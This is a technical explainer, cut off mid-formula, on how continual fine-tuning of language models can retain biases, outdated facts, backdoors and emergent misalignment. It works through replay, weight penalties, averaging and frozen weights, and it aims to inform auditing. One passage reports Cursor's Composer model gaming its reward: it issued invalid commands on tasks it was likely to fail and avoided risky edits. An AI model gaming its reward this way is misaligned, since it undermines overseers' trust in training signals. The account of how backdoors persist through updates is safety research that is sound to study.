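# Retention of unwanted behaviours during continual fine-tuning of language models, and how to audit after updates

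## How language models are updated, and what they keep or lose

Continual fine-tuning means training an existing language model on new data in successive rounds, each starting from the weights the previous round produced. Developers use it to add skills, update facts and correct behaviour after a model's first release. Each round can also damage the model's existing abilities, and researchers have worked since the late 1980s on ways to limit that damage. They have paid much less attention to what else those methods preserve. A model that keeps its skills through an update may also keep its biases, outdated facts and unwanted behaviours, and a developer who tests only the skills will not notice them.

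### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Everything the model has learned, from French grammar to a habit of apologising, is stored in the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Developers can test a checkpoint, return to it if something later goes wrong, or train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

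Most of the computing goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is poor at following instructions, so shorter stages follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a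 maths answer is right.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of these stages, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints from each one. The team first trained the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, on about 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments), then on smaller sets of selected material and long documents, and then put it through SFT, DPO and RL. The whole run took about 56 days, roughly 47 for the base model and 9 for everything after it. At two dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. After the release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

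Other developers use much the same order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL in that sequence, again with a checkpoint from each stage. The order is not universal. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, covers two exceptions. Apertus 1.5 went through RL before DPO and then through a final alignment stage, and a variant of Olmo 3 skipped SFT. Each stage starts from the weights of the one before, so a fault that enters during SFT reaches users only if it survives all the later stages, and the number of those stages depends on the developer.

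### Why developers update an existing model

The most obvious reason to update a language model rather than train a new one is cost. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and describe continual fine-tuning as a way to keep large models current without repeating pretraining. Models need repeated updates because the world keeps changing. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, describes a deployed model as a snapshot of the world at the time of training, which becomes outdated.

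*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an update can go on a modest budget. The team, at the information company Thomson Reuters, retrained all the weights of an openly available model, Qwen3.5-397B, for legal, tax and journalistic work. They estimate that the final training run cost under $450,000, although the whole project, including staff and reusable infrastructure, cost about $40 million. The model's average score over their benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5.

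Some updates come much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on its users' reactions. The team collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result. A full cycle takes about five hours, so an audit that needs a week of expert time would be dozens of versions behind by the time it finished.

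Updates also pass down a chain of organisations. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes general models that one company trains, industry models that others derive from them, and application models further down the chain. It also points out that a new version can resemble the old one without starting from its weights, because developers can reuse data, pipelines and training recipes. A retained fault (an unwanted behaviour present before an update and still present after it) can therefore reach the next version by at least two routes, through the weights or through this reuse, and inspecting the weights covers only the first.

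### Forgetting and the methods against it

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier-learned abilities or behaviours when a model trains on something new. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that improves answers about tax law also alters, slightly or severely, the computation behind answers about cooking. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this happens. In "collision", a few training examples strongly contradict an existing prediction, while in "erosion", many weak conflicts add up over a long training run.

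Never changing a model's weights would prevent forgetting entirely, but the model would learn nothing new. Measures that improve stability (keeping what the model has already learned) tend to reduce plasticity (its capacity to learn new things), and vice versa. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off. The Thomson update was designed around this trade-off and improved most categories, but it still lowered the coding score from 43.9 to 39.9.

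Current models forget less than the term "catastrophic forgetting" suggests. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly after it, and those that changed in the other direction. This method detects changes that comparing averages would miss, since ten lost answers and ten gained ones cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on base models produced low to moderate forgetting overall, with sizeable gains in maths and logic. For models that had already been through instruction training, which is the usual case in continual fine-tuning, small amounts of new data changed little in either direction and larger amounts gave mixed results.

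A model's failure to give an old answer is also weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained models on a sequence of text-classification tasks. Judged by their outputs, the models had often severely forgotten earlier tasks. But a new classifier trained on the frozen network's internal values recovered nearly all of the old performance. The researchers also tried retraining only the final layer, which turns internal values into output words. For models trained with replay or with imitation of an older model, this closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. For plain sequential fine-tuning, it closed about three quarters. Much of the old ability was still in the network, but the output layer no longer turned it into correct answers.

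The study used classification tasks on mostly small models and did not look for harmful behaviours. Still, if a wanted skill can disappear from a model's outputs while remaining in the network, there is no obvious reason why an unwanted behaviour could not do the same. A model that stops showing a fault in tests may therefore still have it.

A protective method is any training method meant to reduce forgetting. Jiang and colleagues survey several families:

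- Replay mixes earlier training examples, or examples that stand in for them, into the new data.
- Weight penalties add a cost for moving the weights that mattered most to earlier abilities.
- Output penalties add a cost when the updated model's answers drift from the old model's; a KL penalty does this with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
- Frozen-weight methods leave the old network alone and put new learning into added modules.
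- Gradient projection confines each weight change to directions that barely affect earlier tasks.
- On-policy training uses answers that the model has just produced itself, which tends to keep its behaviour closer to what it was.

None of these methods includes a check on whether the old behaviour was worth keeping. A developer can add one, for instance by removing bad examples before replaying the rest. Without such a check, success means staying close to the old model or the old data, including their faults.

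### Kinds of unwanted behaviour

These faults differ in their origin and in how easy they are to find. Harmful compliance means carrying out requests the model ought to refuse, such as helping to build a weapon. Social bias means treating or describing people differently because of their sex, race, religion or another group trait. Outdated facts were correct when the model learned them and became faults only because the world changed. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, someone who tampers with training data might make a coding assistant write insecure code whenever a certain phrase occurs, and ordinary testing would miss this unless a tester happened to use the phrase.

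Models also acquire habits and traits that nobody planted or wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and later versions of the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in more and more of their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

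During training, creature words became more common at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data included many examples containing goblins. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in the model's outputs, which then become training data. Users and employees noticed the problem, which no drop in a test score had revealed.

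The process that produced the harmless goblin habit can also produce habits that matter. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Invalid commands therefore carried no penalty, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. The team caught this second habit by monitoring how often the model made edits.

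### Four outcomes of an update

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances fine-tunes its customer-service model to answer questions about a new line of coffee machines. Four things can happen to any behaviour the model had before the update.

| | Kept after the update | Lost in the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanted behaviour** | It still explains correctly how to return a faulty kettle. | It no longer asks for proof of identity before discussing an order. |
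| **Unwanted behaviour** | It still promises a 60-day refund period that the company cut to 30 days last year. | It no longer gives curter replies to customers who write in imperfect English. |

The update can also create a fault that no earlier version had, as happened with Composer's broken commands. The table covers only behaviours that existed before the update.

Standard forgetting scores measure the top row. The usual one is backward transfer, which Kim and colleagues write as

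$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,i} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks, $a_{i,i}$ is the score on task $i$ immediately after the model learned it, and $a_{T,i}$ is the score on the same task at the end of the sequence. Say the customer-service model has had three rounds of training. Its score on returns fell from 90 to 84 by the end, and its score on deliveries from 88 to 86. Backward transfer is the average of −6 and −2, or −4. A result near zero counts as success. But the tasks in the sum are things the developer wanted the model to do, so the model could score a perfect zero and still be promising the 60-day refund.

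This reflects what researchers chose to study more than a flaw in the formula. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) observes that most surveys implicitly assume forgetting is always harmful. It argues that forgetting is sometimes the goal, as when a model should lose private data or biased information. The same formula can be applied to an unwanted behaviour, but a result that would normally count as a loss is then an improvement.

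Süalp and Rezaei (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth*, compared two models of 7 billion weights, one pretrained in the ordinary way and one "grown" by stacking copies of a smaller trained network. They fine-tuned both on three writing tasks in turn and scored forgetting as the average percentage drop from the starting result. On reading comprehension the ordinary model scored 11.9 and the grown model 6.8, so the grown model forgot less. The social bias test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyping sentence than to its counterpart, with 50% as the ideal. Both models started above 50%, so a higher forgetting score is better on this test. The ordinary model scored 11.0 and went from 63.4% to 55.8%, while the grown model scored −0.9 and went from 60.7% to 61.3%.

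The model that kept more of its reading ability also kept its bias, which is a worrying pattern. However, the comparison covers only one pair of fairly weak models, and part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A model that is getting worse at language in general may drift towards 50% because it is less able to tell the two sentences apart. Someone who looked only at the reading-comprehension scores would have chosen the grown model without learning anything about its bias.

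## What a training update does to behaviour outside its data

Süalp and Rezaei trained their two models only on writing tasks, yet one model's bias score fell. A short calculation gives the direction and rough size of such side effects for a single training step.

### The effect of one step

For a behaviour B, such as promising the outdated 60-day refund, the loss $L_B(\theta)$ is the average negative log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a set of answers that show B. A lower loss means the model is more likely to produce these answers, so a fault is stronger when its loss is lower. The gradient $g_B$ lists, for every weight, how fast this loss rises as the weight increases.

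Now train the model for one step on new data D, say questions and answers about coffee machines. Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on D, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$ (also known as the learning rate):

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_D$$

For a small step, a straight line approximates the loss on B well:

$$L_B(\theta') \approx L_B(\theta) + g_B \cdot (\theta' - \theta)$$

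Putting the first equation into the second gives the first-order rule:

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,(g_D \cdot g_B) = -\eta\,\lVert g_D\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert \cos\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients, and the error is of order $\eta^2$. *GRACE* (2026), a method for selecting training data, uses $\cos\varphi$ to compare how much different steps of a worked answer would help a target. Ren and colleagues base their account of forgetting on the same product, with the sign reversed because they track log-probability rather than loss.

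Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the gradients have lengths 2 and 1. The effect then depends only on the cosine:

| Cosine between the gradients | Change in the loss on B | Effect on the fault |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.002 | slightly weaker |
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | −0.012 | stronger |

In the last row, one step makes the refund promise about 1.2% more likely. The derivation does not require D to contain an example of B, so an update on coffee machines can weaken the refund fault, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Searching the new training data for refund promises would not show which.

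Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately. The same reasoning applies, but the calculation must use Adam's actual step instead of $-\eta g_D$.

### Measured gradients

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this kind of forecast on a fault that is absent from the training data. Some models trained on insecure code start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf measured how much more probability a 14-billion-parameter model gave to a misaligned answer than to an acceptable one on such questions, then used gradients to predict how the first Adam step on insecure code would shift this margin. Across 75 groups of questions, the predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts that training produced, up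 to step 375.

That is a good forecast of which questions will move, but a poor one of which dataset is dangerous. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for ordinary harmless chat. Nadaf attributes most of the correlation to some questions being easier to move than others, whatever the training data. In 69% of the groups, the first step on insecure code pushed harder towards misalignment than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But when the trained models wrote free answers, those trained on the teaching version gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on the insecure code.

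*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by contrast, found that gradients from two fine-tuning datasets were often orthogonal (at right angles, with a cosine of zero) or negatively correlated. That analysis covered one group of weights and first subtracted the average gradient, which would remove any component common to all the data. A cosine therefore means little unless a developer compares it with the cosine for harmless data, computed in the same way.

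### Many steps

Real updates take hundreds or thousands of steps, so small effects can add up. With the step size and gradient lengths from the example, a cosine of 0.02 lowers the loss on B by only 0.0004 per step. If the gradients stayed the same, 1,000 steps would lower it by 0.4, making the behaviour about 1.5 times as likely. In practice the gradients change, because each step changes the weights used to compute them. The erosion that Ren and colleagues describe happens through this kind of accumulation.

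The rule also has little to offer for behaviours that a model has learned thoroughly. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) points out that if the old training ended at a minimum of the old loss, the gradient there is zero. The first-order term then vanishes for every possible new dataset, and all forgetting comes from the terms the straight line leaves out:

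$$\Delta L_B \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H_B\,\Delta\theta$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the total movement of the weights and $H_B$ describes how sharply the loss on B curves in each direction. A fault that appears nearly every time, such as a reliable backdoor, also has a gradient close to zero. A reading of "no effect" at the start of an update is therefore weak evidence about the faults that are most firmly in place.

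Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use curvature to explain why harmless fine-tuning can damage safety training. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the space of weights, and that the new task's gradient at first points away from them. The gradient turns as the weights move, and if it turns towards the sensitive directions, movement along them grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training it grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16. A safety test after a short trial run could easily show little damage even if a longer run would cause much more.

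The theorem applies to wanted and unwanted behaviour alike, so a fault that depends on a few sharp directions should be just as fragile. The experimental evidence is more limited, though. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights on seven datasets. They checked for the sensitive directions and for overlap with them, but did not test for fourth-power growth. When they trained all the weights, the overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones. When they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead, the overlap had no clear relation to harmfulness.

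### Suppressing a behaviour and erasing it

The discussion so far concerns the probability of an output. A fall in that probability can mean that training has erased whatever produced the behaviour, or only that the model no longer uses it. Kim and colleagues used classifiers to recover old skills from a frozen network, which showed that a model can retain a skill it no longer uses.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented facts about 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the team briefly retrained copies of it on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so the retraining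 could not have taught the missing answers. Copies made after those 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies made at the end of training on the new people scored 96%.

The same team reduced a chat model's safety score from 100% to 0% with ten training examples, then restored it to about 99% with ten examples of refusals. The second result is less convincing, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score well.

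In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long each kind of loss takes. They used an artificial grammar in which 24 symbols expand into pairs of lower-level symbols. Four rounds of expansion turn one symbol into a string of 16 tokens. Each symbol has six, eight or ten interchangeable expansions, which work like synonyms. They pretrained small networks of 12.6 million weights on the full grammar, then deleted half of the expansions and continued training on strings generated from the rest. This further training introduced no new rules and did not explicitly penalise use of the deleted ones.

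The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output. The share of expansions that used one fell from half to nearly zero at every level of the grammar, beginning with the lowest. But replacing an expansion in the input with a deleted synonym left the networks' internal values almost unchanged, so they still treated the two as meaning the same thing. They could also still use deleted rules in their input to predict what came next. These abilities decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

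The two losses also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Under Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, it travels only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{consistent}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

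Across three learning rates, the number of steps needed to suppress the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the number needed to erase the internal representation was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Luo and colleagues conclude that a consistent gradient suppresses the output, while random noise in the updates slowly builds up and erases the representation. Cutting the learning rate to a third would make suppression take three times as many steps and erasure nine times as many. A lower learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which a fault no longer appears in the output but is still present in the model.

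Pushing down outputs that were already unlikely did not speed up erasure. In one experiment, tokens that were already very unlikely received no further training pressure. The deleted rules stopped becoming rarer, but the network lost its representation of them on the same schedule as before. Constraints on the weights did change the schedule. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, brought erasure forward when it was strong enough. A pull towards the pretrained weights delayed erasure, and a strong pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither changed how quickly the output disappeared. A pull towards earlier weights is a common way to prevent forgetting, and a network trained with one can appear free of a fault while keeping everything it needs to produce it.

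An auditor may not be able to bring back a suppressed behaviour by prompting, even when the network can still relearn it quickly. Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a string, written partly with deleted rules, and let it write the rest. The network used almost none of those rules in the part it wrote. But when retrained on the full grammar after suppression and before erasure, the networks relearned the deleted rules at the three higher levels faster than an untrained network could learn them. After erasure, that advantage was mostly gone. However, relearning started to slow down before the internal representation had changed, so relearning speed does not measure erasure alone.

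The team then repeated the study with real text. They pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English only. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representation of French began to decay only around step 100. Until then, it could recover French almost immediately. After about 1,000 steps, recovery took nearly as long as for a model that had never seen French. The pattern was similar with English and Turkish. So erasure does happen, and in this model it was well under way after about 33 million tokens, which is not a large amount for a language model.

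The explanation also has limits. Luo and colleagues compared their networks with simplified versions that obey the straight-line approximation exactly. The simplified versions matched the timing of suppression only at the lowest level of the grammar and were slower at the others, so even the fast phase is not fully a first-order effect. The experiments also mostly covered fine-tuning on a narrower range of data. When new rules replaced old ones, the networks went through a cycle of forgetting and relearning that the team has not yet analysed in detail.

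### Elasticity

If suppressed behaviour often survives, later training might accidentally bring it back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models are elastic. In this account, a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour when developers try to align it (resistance), and an aligned model tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it (rebound).

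They compare the model to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiff springs stretch little and the soft ones stretch a lot. The size of each dataset plays the part of stiffness:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $F$ is the disturbance, $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small disturbance should move the model about 1,000 times further from the alignment data. On this account, faults from pretraining are stiff and the safety training that covers them is soft. The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, however, which is not how fine-tuning in stages works.

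To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's answers. Training towards an earlier checkpoint gave a lower loss than training towards a later one in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). To test rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The effect grew with model size, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining data.

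Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of rebound. They start from the probability that a model's answer is aligned, meaning that it meets some chosen standard, and work out how one step of SFT changes it. The change has two parts. A "driving force" comes from the training data, and a "rebound force" comes from the model's current outputs. In the simplest case, which ignores similarities between different tokens and examples, the rebound force is

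$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -p^{+}\sum_i a_i^2 + p^{-}\sum_i b_i^2$$

Here $p^{+}$ is the probability that the answer is aligned, and $p^{-} = 1 - p^{+}$. The $a_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token among aligned answers, and the $b_i$ are the corresponding probabilities among the other answers. Each sum of squares is large when the answers are all alike. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and always opens its refusals with the same word, while its harmful answers open with any of ten equally likely words. The force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its refusals also opened with any of ten equally likely words, the force would be only −0.08.

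This changes the elasticity account. The formula depends on pretraining data only through the model's current state, and it works in both directions. At 10% aligned answers, with ten openings on each side, the force becomes +0.08. Consistent with the formula, Huang and colleagues found that models with emergent misalignment moved back towards normal after a few steps on benign data. Models resist being made worse as well as being made better, so the title of Ji and colleagues' paper describes only one of the two directions.

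Researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, ten sentences, ordinary varied answers, or answers in ten different styles. Safety declined faster during later training when the refusals were less varied, even if the later data had nothing to do with safety.

A model that rebounds still carries a trace of its earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion weights on safe answers, reversed the training until its safety score matched the original, and then measured the probability it assigned to the safe answers. The average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the original model and −1.041 in one that had received 1,024 steps of safe training before the reversal. Models with longer earlier training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. Similarly, a few steps of harmful training could restore misalignment that benign training had removed.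 A similar trace may explain why content sometimes returns after unlearning. A past fault can therefore still affect how a model responds to later training, even when its behavioural score is back to normal.

Huang and colleagues present their experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as measurements of the forces, which are too complex to compute in full-size models. The theory also assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. It covers SFT on limited data, not reinforcement learning.

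### From small models to large ones

None of the models in these experiments had more than 14 billion weights, whereas the Thomson update retrained one with 397 billion. The first-order rule still applies at that size because it holds for a small enough step in any smooth model, but the measured cosines and step counts do not carry over. Luo and colleagues found a gap between suppression and erasure that spanned orders of magnitude in the artificial grammar but was much shorter in the bilingual model. When they trained code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to use one formatting style, a gap appeared only in some cases.

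The small studies found suppression without erasure in invented facts, artificial rules and natural languages, which is strong evidence that it can happen. They can't be used to predict how many steps would erase a particular fault from a large model. Ji and colleagues found that rebound grows with model size, which suggests that the problem may get worse, but they tested only three sizes from one model family. The studies also relied on supervised training, while current models go through long stages of reinforcement learning, where both the gradients and the noise could differ.

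## Replay, weight penalties and frozen weights

In plain fine-tuning, the new data alone determines each step. Among protective methods, replay adds gradients from old examples, a weight penalty pulls the weights back towards their earlier values, and freezing keeps some weights fixed. Kim and colleagues observe that many current methods for language models still rely on replay, penalties or imitation of the old model. A fault survives each method in a different way, so a precaution that works for one may do nothing for another.

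### Replay

Replay needs a store of old examples, known as a buffer. During the update, the developer draws part of each training batch from the buffer and the rest from the new data. If $\rho$ is the replayed share, the model trains on

$$L(\theta) = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \rho\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ and $L_{\text{old}}$ are the average losses on the new and the replayed examples. The first-order rule for a behaviour B then has two terms:

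$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\left[(1-\rho)\,g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_B + \rho\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_B\right]$$

The customer-service example again uses a step size of 0.01 and gradient lengths of 2 for each dataset and 1 for the refund fault. Suppose the gradient for the coffee-machine data has a cosine of −0.1 with the fault's gradient, so that this data alone would slowly weaken the fault, while the gradient for the replayed conversations has a cosine of 0.6. If a quarter of each batch is replay, the loss on the fault falls by 0.0015 per step, so the fault gets stronger. The two effects cancel when one example in seven is replayed.

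The most obvious way for replay to preserve a fault is through examples of the fault in the buffer. Last year's conversations include promises of a 60-day refund, which were correct at the time, and replay trains the model on them again. A developer can find and delete those conversations. But the second term depends only on the gradients, so the remaining conversations may still push the model towards the old promise, for instance because they share its wording.

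The usual ways of choosing replay examples do little to keep unwanted behaviours out of the buffer. Jiang and colleagues list methods that pick the most typical examples of each class, the ones closest to a decision boundary, or the most varied set. For instruction training, one method sets the amount of replay by how similar the tasks are and favours diverse, information-rich examples. An unwanted answer, such as a promise of a 60-day refund, could score well on any of these criteria, and methods that pick typical examples would tend to select a typical one. Some methods store the network's internal values instead of text, which makes the buffer much harder to search for bad answers. Others use examples written by the old model, which can reproduce its unwanted behaviours as well as its skills.

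Replay also protects some abilities better than others. In *Beyond Retention*, Meng (2026) trained a language model of about 1.5 billion weights on four tasks in turn: identifying a writer's stance, summarising meetings, writing Python code and answering science questions. After training, accuracy on the stance task was 76% with replay and 63% without. Replay lowered the scores on code, from 10.5% to 8.4%, and on science questions, the newest task, from 73% to 67%. Meng concludes that replay damages highly structured skills, but a two-point gap between two very low code scores is weak evidence for that. The results do show that good retention of one ability is weak evidence that another will be retained, and there is no reason to expect faults to be retained more uniformly.

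### Weight penalties and averaging

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, keeps no old examples during the update. Instead, the developer stores two numbers for each weight when the old training ends: its value $\theta_i^*$ and an estimate $F_i$ of how much it matters. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) writes the loss for the new training as

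$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The penalty works like a spring on every weight. $F_i$ sets the stiffness of each spring, and $\lambda$ scales them all. The stiffness comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives as

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

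This is the average squared gradient over old inputs $x$ and answers $y$. Squaring matters because the average gradient can be zero at the end of training even when individual examples still depend on the weight. If one example has a gradient of +2 and another −2, the average gradient is 0 but the average squared gradient is 4.

The penalty has a justification in probability theory. After training on old data A and new data N, Bayes' rule gives

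$$\log p(\theta\mid A,N) = \log p(N\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid A) + \text{constant}$$

The term $\log p(N\mid\theta)$ is the new-task loss with its sign reversed. The term $\log p(\theta\mid A)$ contains all the information the old data provides about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. EWC approximates $p(\theta\mid A)$ with a Gaussian centred on the old weights, using $F_i$ as the precision for each weight. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the penalty grows with the square of each weight's distance from its old value. The derivation does not distinguish between correct and incorrect things the model learned from the old data.

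A model with a single weight is enough to see the effect. Let the old value be 0 and let the new task have its minimum at 1, so that the total loss is

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda F\theta^2$$

Setting the derivative $(\theta-1)+\lambda F\theta$ to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda F}$$

Now suppose that the model has a fault which disappears only when $\theta$ rises above 0.6.

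| $\lambda F$ | Final $\theta$ | Remaining new-task loss | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | gone |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.020 | gone |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.056 | gone |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | kept |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.281 | kept |

The fault survives whenever $\lambda F$ is at least two thirds. Longer training would not remove it, because 0.5 is already the minimum of the total loss when $\lambda F = 1$. The developer would have to lower $\lambda$, which would also weaken the penalty's protection of every useful ability.

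In a real network, the penalty barely protects a fault that relies on weights with a low $F_i$, but a fault that shares weights with an important skill gets the same protection as the skill. Developers estimate $F_i$ from a sample of old data, and 200 images were enough for the small image models in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Leaving refund conversations out of the sample would reduce the protection of weights that only those conversations use, but not of weights that all polite answers to customers use. Important weights can be very stable even without the penalty. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that neurons with high Fisher values changed far less than randomly chosen ones in an image model trained with a form of replay.

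Researchers disagree somewhat about how practical EWC is for language models. Meng says the Fisher calculation requires too much computation for models with billions of weights. Jiang and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which a penalty of this kind reduced the loss of earlier abilities during continued pretraining of Google's Gemma 2 language models. They also describe a version that applies the penalty only to the small matrices of a low-rank adapter.

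Averaging the weights of several models can preserve a fault without any penalty during training. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, write the merged model as $\theta_m = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is a common starting model, the $\theta_i$ are versions fine-tuned from it, and each $\lambda_i$ sets how much of that version's change to include. In the one-weight example, an equal average of the old model (0) and the fully updated one (1) gives 0.5, which keeps the fault. A fault in the starting model enters the merged model in full unless the fine-tuned versions had moved away from it. A fault that only one version acquired enters in proportion to that version's $\lambda_i$, so averaging might make it too weak to show. Zhu and colleagues describe how a backdoor in one component can still reach the merged model, though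 their experiments centre on models that match images with text.

### Frozen layers and low-rank adapters

Freezing divides the weights into a fixed group $\theta_f$ and a trainable group $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_f' = \theta_f, \qquad \theta_t' = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_t}L_{\text{new}}$$

Freezing weights is equivalent to an elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty that is infinite for the frozen weights and zero for the others. In the first-order rule, only the gradient components for trainable weights count. An update cannot erase a fault that depends entirely on frozen layers, but the trainable layers may learn to override it. The fault then disappears from the output while the frozen weights behind it remain unchanged.

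Some methods reserve separate weights for each task and freeze them once the model has learned that task. The model's answers on earlier tasks then stay exactly the same, including any faults. These methods also need to know which task each input belongs to, so they are poorly suited to a general chatbot.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a whole weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

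$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

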